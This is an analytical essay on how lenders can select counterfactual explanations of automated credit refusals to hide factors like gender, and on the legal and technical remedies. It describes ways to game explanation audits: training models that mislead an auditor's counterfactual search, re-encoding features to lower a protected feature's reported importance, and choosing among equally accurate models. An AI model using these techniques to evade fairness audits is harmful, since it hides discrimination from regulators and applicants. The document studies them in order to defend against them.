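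In the loan example, the exchange rate between income and age determines whether gender appears. With g and p both at 1, the rule selects e3 if a year of age counts for less than about €2,830 of income, and e1 if it counts for more. The five candidates happened to give a rate of €2,000. If the bank instead takes its scale from a fixed set of past customers, as a careful rule should, with ages from 18 to 75 and incomes from zero upwards, the rule selects e1 when the richest customer earns more than about €161,000. The bank could then control whether the letter mentions gender by keeping or removing one outlier in the reference data.

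A common alternative, which is less sensitive to outliers, divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adds up the results. The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. Barocas and colleagues report that the literature has mostly converged on this heuristic, but it fails for yes/no features. If more than half of the people in the data are men, the MAD for gender is zero, and dividing by zero makes a change of gender infinitely large. The bank has to choose a number to use instead of zero, and that number sets the weight on gender.

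Even the way a program stores a feature can act as a weight. Programs often turn a category into several yes/no columns, one for each possible value. If the bank stores job type in two columns (temporary and permanent) and gender in one, changing the job type alters two numbers, while changing gender alters only one. The squared distance of e3 then rises to 2.05, and e1 wins easily. If gender takes two columns and job type one, e3 wins easily. Each choice multiplies one weight by 1.41, although a 2% change was enough to change which explanation wins.

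Counting changed features avoids these weights, but the bank can still decide what counts as a change. If it ignores changes within a €2,500 income band or a five-year age band, raising income from €25,000 to €26,000 and age from 30 to 31 no longer counts. Then e3 changes only the job type, while e1 still changes income and gender, so the sparsity rule now selects e3 instead of e1.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found experimentally that grouping or re-encoding a feature changes its reported importance. It also found that someone can deliberately lower the importance rank of a protected feature, such as race, by searching for a transformation that does so while keeping the explanation acceptably faithful to the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the effect appears even if the trained model stays the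 same and only the input representation changes.

There is no standard metric that a regulator could require to avoid these choices. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists more than half a dozen distance measures used for counterfactuals and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. The earlier *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* left the choice of metric to depend on the case. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a chosen distance may not match the similarity the model uses internally, which is a reason to base the metric on the model, but it treats finding a better measure as an open problem.

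### Features that never appear

The bank can also decide which features an explanation may mention, and it can reasonably justify excluding changes to gender on the grounds that explanations should offer practical advice. Barocas and colleagues point out that even when no feature is excluded, a method that looks for the features easiest to change may hide that a decision depended largely on a characteristic like race. It may also mislead people into thinking that the outcome was under their control.

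*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an example in which the bank breaks no rule. The bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, and his age weighs most against him. He would have been approved if he were five to ten years younger, or if he had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. A rule that allows only actionable changes always selects the explanation based on debt and income. The applicant learns how he might qualify, but not that he was too close to retirement, which might have been grounds for a complaint.

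They argue that such explanations also shift responsibility. In their deliberately absurd comparison, a landlord has used flammable building materials that violate fire regulations. When tenants ask why a fire spread so fast, the landlord could truthfully reply that it would not have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed fountains instead. The tenants could act on this answer next time, but the answer hides the landlord's fault.

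Two less visible changes to the data have similar effects. The bank can merge a sensitive feature with another one. The German Credit data set, which many of the studies above use, records sex and marital status as a single feature, so an explanation can list a change of "personal status" without mentioning sex. Or the bank can leave gender out of the model, often with good reason under anti-discrimination law. The model may then rely on something that correlates with gender, such as a career break, but no counterfactual can include gender, however well an auditor checks the ranking.

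An auditor needs to know only what the model does when one input, such as gender or race, changes, and this has a definite answer. A bank could also cite a philosophical argument to justify banning such changes from explanations, but that argument applies to claims about the person's life. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that interpreting a statement such as "if you had been a man" requires a theory of which alternative world it describes, and that some theories may not support the change at all. They conclude that when the aim is to understand the model, an explanation may include impossible changes if the model's training allowed for them.

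Barocas and colleagues explain that United States credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, without leaving any out. The official interpretation suggests finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either people who just passed or all applicants. Neither method ranks factors by how easy they are to change, so one the applicant can't change may come first. However, the law doesn't define a principal reason precisely, and the lender can still choose between the two comparison groups.

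A rule for selecting loan explanations must also specify which outcome they explain. Most counterfactual methods treat acceptance as a single outcome, but lenders also set an interest rate. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who learns that a higher income would qualify her for a loan, but not that it would qualify her only for a high-interest one. She may need to make quite different changes to get a cheaper loan. A rule that selects the closest accepted profile will tend to point to the most expensive loan, because the borrower reaches that threshold first. The bank profits from this without manipulating anything, so it has little reason to write a better rule.

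### Choosing the model instead

A bank that can't choose the rule can still choose the model it is applied to. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that pass a common fairness audit. The auditor compares how far people in two groups would have to change to get a favourable decision, and finds little difference. But if the bank slightly alters the favoured group's records beforehand, the same search finds much closer counterfactuals for that group.

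In one illustration, a 32-year-old man would have to be two and a half years older, borrow $210 less and take two months longer to repay to get a loan. If the bank enters his age as 32.5, he only has to borrow $15 less and take one extra month. The table shows average distances for two of the four search methods tested. The protected groups are majority-black communities in the crime data and women in the credit data.

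| Data and search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group, altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, gradient search | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Communities and Crime, DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |
| German Credit, gradient search | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| German Credit, DiCE | 6.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Across all four methods and both data sets, the alteration made the counterfactuals between 1.8 and 20.1 times closer. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network, and some were slightly more accurate. The evidence that they would pass an audit is less consistent. On German Credit, one of the other methods has group averages of 10.5 and 14.0, which don't match the disparity of 0.06 that the paper reports for it.

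This form of the objection seems weaker to me than it first appears. An auditor who reruns the search on the applicant's true record will notice if the bank used an altered one. The closer counterfactuals are also real, because Slack and colleagues measure their distance from the unaltered record. The ordinary search gets stuck before it reaches them. Under a rule that requires the closest counterfactual and a proof that nothing closer exists, the bank would have to return one of these or something closer. Slack and colleagues themselves call for explanations with such guarantees. The difficulty is practical, because their networks have 800 hidden units and the exact solver that Ignatiev and colleagues used was fast on networks with 24.

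Without an exact solver, the remedies reduce accuracy. Starting the gradient search from a randomly shifted point reduced the advantage on the crime data from a factor of 20.1 to 1.2, but accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. Smaller networks also reduced the advantage, with a similar loss of accuracy. Letting the search use fewer features reduced it with little loss of accuracy, but if the bank chooses which features to drop, it can drop the sensitive ones.

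Slack and colleagues assume that whoever builds the model knows which search the auditor will use. They defend this by noting that regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. Announcing the rule early prevents the bank from switching rules after it sees an application, but it also tells the bank which search its next model would have to mislead. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a model built to mislead one search would also mislead another.

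A bank can manipulate explanations by choosing among ordinary models, without building a special one. Sharma and colleagues used automated searches to find accurate models that hid a chosen feature, and a directed search found them three times faster on average than random sampling. Some of the models reversed a feature's apparent effect. On one heart disease data set, the default model showed a different relation between height and disease than several more accurate models did. An exact solver doesn't prevent this manipulation, because the closest counterfactual really does differ between models. Nor does a proof of training, since the bank trained the chosen model honestly.

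Sharma and colleagues found that a data set is more vulnerable to manipulation when its features carry overlapping information. A model can then predict equally well from either of two features, so a bank can choose which one appears in its explanations. If gender contains information that no other feature has, dropping it makes the model less accurate, which a regulator could notice.

Some substitutions may also be detectable. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers a provider that swaps in a model with identical predictions but misleading explanations. A "Rashomon set" is a set of models that perform about equally well. The paper proposes a check called AXE, which detected the swap every time in the paper's tests. AXE evaluates feature-importance scores, so an auditor would have to adapt it before using it on counterfactuals.

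### What a fixed rule still prevents

The objection shows only that the bank keeps some freedom. Suppose a regulator accepts any of three rules, and that a bank applying them honestly would mention gender in 60%, 40% and 20% of its letters. Suppose also that whether an applicant's letter would mention gender under one rule is independent of whether it would under the others.

| Who chooses the rule, and when | Letters that mention gender |
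|---|---|
| The bank, separately for each applicant | 5% |
| The bank, once for all applicants | 20% |
| A lottery, once for all applicants | 40% on average |

A bank that chooses a rule separately for each person has to mention gender only when all three rules do, which happens in 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 5%, of cases. If it must use one rule for everyone, it can pick the rule that mentions gender least, but gender still appears in 20% of cases, about four times as often. A rule drawn by lot would mention gender in 40% of cases on average, so the objection is partly right, because the bank can still halve the mentions of gender by choosing the rule.

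The result depends on how much the rules disagree about individual applicants. If everyone who hears about gender under the strictest rule would also hear about it under the other two, the bank can't get below 20% by choosing a rule separately for each applicant, and fixing the rule gains nothing. Real rules probably fall between these cases, because they rank many of the same candidates.

A bank that chooses its rule in advance also has less information. In the loan example, the bank could use a weight of 1.03 to change the result only because it could see the candidates. For another applicant, the same weight might bring gender into the letter or make no difference. A bank with few past cases may also pick a rule that seems useful only by chance. Suppose it tests twenty rules, each on a separate sample of 100 past applicants, and every rule would put gender in 30% of letters in the long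 run. The best of the twenty will typically put gender in about 21% of the letters in its sample, but it will still do so in 30% of letters to new applicants.

This protection disappears for a bank with many past applicants and a stable clientele. With 10,000 records per rule, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so the bank can easily tell a 20% rule from a 40% one. Simulating twenty rules on 10,000 applicants would take one computer only about eleven days, at the 4.62 seconds per case that Khouna and colleagues measured on the Adult data. Large lenders, which send the most letters, therefore gain the most from choosing their own rule.

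A bank that must use a single rule can't choose explanations that protect it only against the applicants it expects to complain, unless it writes exceptions into the rule. A rule that ranks counterfactuals by distance for applicants under 35 and by sparsity for everyone else is still a fixed rule. With enough such conditions, the bank could treat every kind of applicant differently. A regulator should therefore limit how complicated a rule may be, or ask for a reason for each exception.

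Such a limit conflicts with making explanations useful. Barocas and colleagues argue that the most sensible scale is how hard a change would be for the applicant, which differs from person to person. A year's wait may be easy for one applicant but ruinous for another who needs the money now. But setting the weights individually lets the bank influence each letter again. The bank would also need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, so she would have to give up privacy to get advice that respects her autonomy.

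Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and they suggest considering fiduciary duties, such as a lawyer's duty to act in a client's interests. Such a duty would apply to a lender's reasons for choosing a rule, which a rerun or a proof can't test. Whoever enforced it would need to know which other rules the lender could have chosen and how they would have treated the applicants.

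A published rule provides part of that evidence, because anyone can calculate which explanations it hides. Under straight-line distance, any explanation that changes gender is at least g away from the applicant. If g is 2 and her letter contains an explanation at a distance of 1.025, she can infer nothing about gender, because the rule would have ranked every explanation that changes gender lower. A high weight on gender therefore works like a ban on such explanations, and a consumer group could object to it before the bank sends any letters. Publishing the rule helps less when the alternatives look equally reasonable, as with the choice of where the income bands begin.

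Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reach a similar position by comparing the problem with p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They want people who build explanation methods to "pre-register" their assumptions and keep to the method even when a recipient would prefer another explanation. They concede that every counterfactual method can be hacked to some extent, because someone with a motive can still search the possibilities.

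Sullivan and Kasirzadeh hope to reduce this manipulation by requiring each decision to come with an explanation of its core reasons, and treating actionable advice as a separate recommendation. In the retirement example, the 65-year-old would receive both. The bank could then no longer use actionability as an excuse, because it wouldn't have to choose between explaining the decision and giving advice. However, this wouldn't settle which metric to use. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't provide a method for finding core reasons, and they acknowledge that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for it.

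### Comparing the rule with its alternatives

A sensitivity report would show how the result changes under other reasonable rules. For the applicant in the loan example, it might look like this, with ties going to the lower-numbered candidate.

| Rule | First place | Mentions gender |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest changed features | e1 | yes |
| Fewest changed features, ignoring changes within a band | e3 | no |
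| Straight-line distance | e3 | no |
| Straight-line distance, job type weighted 1.03 | e1 | yes |
| Straight-line distance, job type in two columns | e1 | yes |
| Straight-line distance, gender in two columns | e3 | no |
| Straight-line distance, gender unchangeable | e3 | no |
| Largest single change (all five tie) | e1 | yes |

Four of the eight rules select an explanation that mentions gender, so the absence of gender from her letter is weak evidence about the model. This doesn't show that the bank chose its rule in bad faith. If all eight rules had selected e3, she could have relied on the letter more.

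The bank could easily distort such a report by filling it with variants that favour its own rule, so someone else should choose the alternatives, perhaps from lists that researchers have already assembled. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) computes seven widely used measures, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data. Another of the seven, completeness, measures the share of the model's SHAP feature importance that belongs to the features the explanation changes. Adding completeness to a rule would make the rule less likely to avoid a decisive feature, though the bank could still influence the SHAP scores through the encoding.

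Sending every applicant a full table would disclose a lot about the model. Barocas and colleagues warn that people could reconstruct the model from enough explanations, and that firms will resist for this reason. A bank could instead run a few thousand past cases through each alternative rule and publish only the share of letters that would mention each protected feature. In the example with three rules, a bank that had chosen the 20% rule would have to publish that figure beside 40% and 60%. It would also have to explain its choice, and might have a good reason, such as more plausible advice.

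If outsiders set the rule, the bank can still adapt its model to it. A lottery could make this harder. The bank would first commit to its model, and the regulator would then draw the year's rule at random from an approved list. To be sure of hiding gender, the bank would need a model that hides it under every rule on the list. Such a model may exist, especially if other features carry the same information, but it should be harder to find than one that works for a single known rule.

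### Measuring the freedom that remains

How much the objection matters is partly an empirical question. Let q(r, f) be the share of letters that mention gender when a bank applies rule r to model f. A bank that has to fix both can still choose which rule and model to fix. The difference between the highest and lowest q over all the rules and models that a regulator would accept measures this remaining freedom. Comparing it with the share of applicants for whom some accepted combinations mention gender and others don't shows how much fixing the rule and model achieves. In the example with three rules and one model, the difference is 40 percentage points, while a bank that chooses separately for each applicant can decide whether gender appears for 76% of applicants.

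Existing studies of counterfactuals mostly measure a provider's freedom to choose case by case. Brughmans and colleagues found that a provider can leave out 99.6% of features, but they let it pick a different method for every applicant. Nobody seems to have measured how much a provider can hide if it must use one method for everyone, although the 192,000 explanations from their study should be enough for a first estimate.

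Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define a closer measure for the choice of model, called "explanation hackability". They start with a set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. For each feature, they calculate the share of these models that rank it among the k most important. The score is 1 minus the highest share. A score of 0.6 means that the feature most often ranked in the top k is ranked there by only 40% of the models.

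Researchers compared two programs that build models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets. AutoGluon produced more near-best models than H2O, but their explanations differed much less. H2O users therefore have more scope to choose a model for its explanation, and counting the available models is a poor way to measure a bank's freedom to choose an explanation. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because the researchers used the same kind of importance score for all AutoGluon models but a different kind for H2O's deep learning models.

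The score also doesn't measure whether a bank can change how high a protected feature ranks, which matters most here. Suppose every near-best model ranks income first, and half of them rank gender among the top three. A bank could then choose whether gender appears near the top, but the score would be zero, which Woźnica and colleagues interpret as leaving no room for manipulation. A regulator would need a separate figure for each protected feature, calculated from counterfactuals instead of importance scores.

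The most direct test of the objection would imitate a dishonest bank. Researchers would search the accepted rules and models for the combination whose explanations mention gender least often to a lender's past applicants, then apply it to later applicants. If its explanations still mentioned gender much less often than those from a randomly drawn combination, the objection would hold for that lender. Researchers would need several years of records from real lenders, because a data set of 1,000 people, such as German Credit, is too small to show whether a rule hides gender consistently or did so by chance.

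## Who should set the rule, and could the recipient choose instead?

A bank that writes its own selection rule can look for one that suits it. Lawmakers and courts, a sector-wide standards body, or the refused applicant could make the choice instead.

### What European data protection law requires

The EU's highest court came close to this question in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. It declined to say more, citing trade secrets.

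The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision with serious effects. A Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need, and the expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. With these four items and the pass mark, CK could have worked out every counterfactual herself. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores it had calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that CK could check the information.

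The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment entitles her to an explanation that is easier to read but less complete. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't specify which change the company has to report, so any of the five candidates in the loan example would fit the wording.

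The judgment does rule out one kind of manipulation, since a provider can't satisfy the GDPR by explaining a harmless substitute model. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting accompanied a favourable score, but the operator had apparently acted on an unfavourable one. The Court held that, if so, the company must explain how it arrived at the result the operator used.

Choosing among true counterfactuals of the real model is different, but an applicant could argue that the choice still matters. The Court described the main purpose of this right as enabling people to express their view and contest the decision, and an explanation that the bank picked because it leaves her nothing to contest would defeat that purpose. This argument seems promising for a future case, but the Court didn't go that far.

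The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a business secret. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, and binds their staff to secrecy. An authority can therefore legally obtain the model, the method and the seeds, and rerun the selection. But the Court treated the handover as a way to settle what CK may see, and did not tell authorities to check how a company chose its explanation.

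The GDPR may change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that in mid-August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation to amend it.

### The AI Act and its uncertain start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's "main elements". The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, confirms that the high-risk list includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

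The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a fully automated refusal will probably still fall under the GDPR. The article should matter more when a bank employee uses a model's output to make the decision. In that case, a counterfactual that changes the model's output may not change the decision, because the employee might have refused the applicant even if the model had recommended her. The article has no rule for choosing the "main elements", so a bank could defend almost any short list of factors that played a part.

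artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the right applies. In July 2026, however, the EU adopted a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the requirements for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. The text on EUR-Lex postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, whereas Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise has the Omnibus leaving the general start date unchanged for provisions that have no date of their own. On a literal reading, then, the right has applied since August 2026.

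*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that the right's practical reach follows the high-risk timetable. The amended Act supports this view in two ways. Most of Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, has been postponed, so for now Article 86 refers to a category that has no legal force. Also, once the postponed chapter applies, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly. An applicant refused today would therefore have trouble relying on Article 86. A private bank that puts its scoring system into use before December 2027 and makes no significant design changes after that could stay outside the article indefinitely. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

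*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the drafters added Article 86 late. It argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for credit scoring, and that lawyers should read "explanation" broadly, to include a rationale or supporting evidence. A bank that has to justify a refusal can't do so with a counterfactual that is true but irrelevant. But the bank would still choose which justification to offer, and the applicant would need some way to test whether the model relied on it.

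### The American rule on principal reasons

United States law comes closer to a selection rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, contains the duty Barocas and colleagues described to state principal reasons. Its official commentary suggests two ways to choose those reasons, comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants, but allows any other method that produces substantially similar results.

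The two methods can disagree. In this invented scorecard, the pass mark is 170 and the applicant has 110 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Years in job | 20 | 46 | 26 | 48 | 28 |
| Credit history | 50 | 70 | 20 | 72 | 22 |

If the lender states two reasons, the first method gives years in the job and credit history, and the second gives income and years in the job. A lender that does not want to discuss its use of credit histories can choose the second method. The commentary does not fix the number of reasons, but it says more than four are unlikely to help. With three reasons, both methods would give the same factors here, in a different order.

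This is still much less freedom than a provider of counterfactuals has. The lender can't omit a factor because the applicant can't change it, and it can't set her a discouragingly hard target, because principal reasons contain no targets. It doesn't even have to say how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Principal reasons therefore limit manipulation, but they don't tell her how much would have had to change.

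The rule also fits a scorecard better than a modern model such as a boosted tree. A scorecard awards points for each factor, so anyone can subtract one column from another. With a boosted tree, a lender first has to divide the score among the features using a method such as SHAP, which reintroduces the choices of encoding and comparison group that a scorecard mostly avoids.

| Legal source | What the lender must explain | Rule for selecting the explanation | Choice left to the lender |
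|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | The procedure and principles it actually applied | None | Which changes in the data to report |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | None | Which elements count as main |
| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Two suggested methods, neither compulsory | The comparison group, and how to divide the score |

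None of these rules requires the lender to commit to a method before seeing the case. Lawmakers could add that requirement without deciding which metric is best.

### Standards for a whole sector

Legislatures and courts are badly placed to choose a distance measure, because a statute that named a metric would be hard to correct and a court rules on one dispute at a time. This is one argument for the sector-wide specifications that Hinns and colleagues recommend. In banking, a common specification would also let an applicant compare letters from two lenders and let auditors use the same software for every lender.

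A financial supervisor, a data protection authority or an equality body could set the rule. The supervisor knows the lenders' models, the data protection authority can demand access to them, and the equality body knows which omissions harm people. The Omnibus strengthens the case for an equality body. Under the text on EUR-Lex, authorities that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain, through the market surveillance authority, machine-readable copies of documents that companies keep under the AI Act. This power covers documents, so an equality body couldn't use it to rerun a search unless the documents included the full specification.

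*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests one form such a document might take, an Explanation Card that describes an explanation algorithm and its limitations. The paper links the cards to Article 13 of the AI Act, which governs the information that developers give to the organisations using their systems, and to Article 86. A card could record the metric, the scaling, the forbidden changes and the tie-breaking rule. It would standardise how a bank describes its rule, but the bank would still choose the rule.

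Regulation B's commentary is perhaps the closest precedent for a common rule, since it names ways of ranking. The European Commission could go further in its guidelines on the AI Act, but the Omnibus directs it towards other articles, including those on risk management and human oversight, and doesn't mention Article 86. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to pay particular attention to small and medium-sized firms, local public authorities and the sectors most affected. Banks can cite that requirement when they ask for a hearing, but it doesn't list people who receive automated decisions.

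Providers could end up shaping the standard because they have the engineers to draft it and the records to test it on. A large lender can test twenty candidate rules on its past applicants before the first meeting, while a consumer group with no records can only argue about principles. If the lender's preferred rule is adopted, the lender gains an official defence for explanations it would otherwise have to justify itself.

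How bad this would be depends on how similar the lenders are. Suppose three banks with the same number of refused applicants have to choose among three rules. The table shows how often each rule would put gender in their letters.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Bank B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Bank C | 40% | 20% | 60% |

If each of the three banks writes its own rule, gender appears in 20% of each bank's letters. Under any common rule, it appears in 40% on average, and the banks can't agree on a slanted rule because each wants a different one. But if all three had Bank A's figures, they would all choose Rule 3, and the common standard wouldn't restrict any of them. Lenders that buy their scores from the same company will tend to have similar figures, so common standards are weakest in markets where one supplier scores every applicant.

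A standard-setter could reduce the imbalance by requiring anyone who proposes a rule to publish this kind of table from its own records. It could also let a consumer group or equality body commission the same calculation. Banks could still adapt their models to even a well-chosen standard, and the standard-setter would still have to decide whether an explanation should help applicants succeed next time or challenge the refusal.

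### Why contesting a decision needs more than one counterfactual

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that no single counterfactual can provide both recourse and contestability. Recourse helps someone get a better decision in future, while contestability gives her a basis for demanding that the institution revoke the decision it has made. For contestability, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to warrant a review, even if it doesn't prove her case.

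Recourse is cooperative because the applicant accepts the refusal as valid and wants to know what to do. Contesting the refusal is adversarial because she suspects an error, and the institution may lose trust or face liability if she finds one. Explanations for the two purposes also rarely use the same features. Recourse depends on features she can change, but a complaint usually rests on ones the institution had no right to use, such as race or gender, which she can't easily change.

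Their argument also challenges the ranking that the definition of cherry-picking depends on. In one of their examples, a company rejects Kenji for a job. He would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change by the chosen metric. He would also have been hired if he were white, which is a larger change by that metric. Huang and Grote hold that he may rely on the second counterfactual even though it ranks lower, as long as the decision's dependence on race is robust enough to trigger a review. If the company gave him only the first, it would follow its rule but withhold the information he needed.

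They reject Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy for explanation hacking for the same reason. An explanation of the main reason Kenji was rejected might not mention race, but he would have grounds to complain if race made any difference to the outcome.

A longer standard letter can't easily cover everything either. Changing only a woman's race or only her gender might not have got her an interview, even though changing both would have. Someone who wants to rule out discrimination therefore has to check every combination of changes. Three yes/no features that the employer is not allowed to use give seven combinations, five give 31, and ten give 1,023.

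This growth may be less of an obstacle than it looks. If belonging to a favoured group never lowers anyone's chances, a single test that changes all the features at once can rule out every smaller combination. Further tests are needed only if that one reverses the decision. This shortcut is a sensible place to start, but it fails if, for example, the model favours white women over white men.

Some complaints don't concern forbidden features. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. That is reasonable for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition that tends to leave him with too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him grounds to contest the prediction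 only because he knows about his condition, which the model doesn't take into account.

In another example, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants their data and asking them to confirm it, which takes less work and finds every such error. European law already supports this remedy. The Court of Justice pointed out that people have a separate right to access their data and check that they are correct.

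### Letting the recipient ask

Huang and Grote propose that recipients should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. They illustrate this with the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers turned him down for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit.

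Many counterfactuals might have been true of Behm. A provider that could choose might have told him that he needed more work experience, or that he would have got an interview with a PhD. Neither would have helped him contest the decision. If he could query the model, he might proceed as follows:

1. He tells the case worker about his diagnosis, and that reports from earlier jobs show it didn't affect his work.
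2. The case worker suspects that the personality test is the link. Behm may not have seen this himself, since nothing in the rejection connects his illness to the test.
3. They ask the model whether he would have got an interview with a better test result and everything else unchanged.
4. If the answer is no, the complaint has lost its basis, and they can spend the next query on another suspicion, such as race.
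5. If the answer is yes, they still have to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it was irrelevant to the job. The job reports support the second point.

The answer in step 5 would also be true of another applicant with the same test result whose illness had affected his work, but it would be less useful to him. No automatic rule could have determined which of the two men needed this counterfactual, because the employer's model never received the facts that distinguish them. Behm can also get a useful answer without giving the employer his job reports. This addresses the problem Barocas and colleagues raised, that a provider can personalise its explanations only by learning more about people's lives.

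Queries would work well in the loan example too. Suppose the bank has sent the woman the explanation about a permanent job. She asks whether she would have got the loan as a man with everything else unchanged, and the answer is no. If she stops there, she will wrongly conclude that gender plays no part. A case worker would suggest also asking about a woman and a man who each earn €28,000 and are otherwise like her. The model rejects the woman and approves the man.

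This is strong evidence that the model treats women differently, but it isn't clear that she can use it to overturn her own refusal, because a man with her actual income would also have been refused. Huang and Grote distinguish complaints about individual decisions from the question of whether an institution should use a model at all, and her finding seems to concern the second. She may need to take it to a regulator instead of the bank's complaints department.

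### What queries give away

Huang and Grote acknowledge that people could use queries to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. They conclude that the number of queries must be limited, but don't propose a limit. How much a query reveals depends on the kind of answer it returns, and simple cases show that the explanations banks might already send can reveal more than a query does.

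For a linear model with continuous features, the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance gives the applicant one point on the flat boundary and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Together these determine the boundary, so a single letter with exact figures would let the applicant predict every decision the model makes. A bank that rounds the figures in its letters would reveal less.

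A query of the kind Huang and Grote propose returns only yes or no. An applicant with ten queries could use them all on income, halving the range each time. If her threshold lies within a range of €100,000, she can locate it to within about €98, which gives her one point near the boundary. In a linear model with 20 features, 20 applicants who each find such a point and share it could normally reconstruct the boundary approximately. They would need 200 answers in total, whereas one exact closest counterfactual would be enough.

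| What the recipient gets | Roughly what it takes to copy a linear model with 20 continuous features |
|---|---|
| Exact closest counterfactual | 1 letter |
| Yes or no answers | 200 answers, or 20 people with 10 queries each |

Copying a forest or neural network would take many more answers because its boundary is more complicated, but a limit per person wouldn't stop people from pooling their answers. If 100,000 refused applicants pooled ten each, they would have a million labelled profiles, a thousand times as many as the German Credit data contain. A competitor could train a fairly good copy on them. It might have trouble recruiting so many people, but it could also submit applications under false names.

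Protecting the privacy of past customers needs a different remedy. One approach adds random noise to the system's answers. Each answer then reveals only a little about the training data, but these disclosures add up, so the system can give only a limited number of answers. Noise also weakens the evidence. Suppose each answer has a 75% chance of being correct, and an applicant thinks there is a 5% chance that gender decided her case. A "yes" raises this to only about 14%, which may not be enough to trigger a review. She could ask again until the noise averages out, but that would undo the privacy protection.

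The bank could instead limit how much any one customer's record can influence the model during training, which is called differentially private training. The answers then depend only on the finished model, so past customers stay protected however many questions people ask. Huang and Grote's conclusion that privacy requires a limit on queries is therefore too general. But private training usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

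The case worker could submit the queries instead of the applicant to prevent copying. If the case worker belonged to a data protection authority, the GDPR's duty of secrecy would apply. She could run hundreds of queries and tell the applicant only about those that support a complaint. Under the Court's ruling on trade secrets, confidential information already goes to the same authority, so this would extend an existing arrangement. It would also conceal the applicant's suspicions from the bank. When an applicant asks the bank directly about gender, she alerts it that she is considering a discrimination claim.

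### What the provider could still control

If the recipient chooses the question, the provider loses its main opportunity to cherry-pick, because it no longer decides which counterfactual to report. But it could still decide which features appear on the query form, and a form without gender would have the same effect as a rule that forbids changes to gender. If the model leaves out gender but relies on career breaks, the answer will always be no when the recipient asks whether a different gender would have changed the decision, and the recipient has to know to ask about career breaks.

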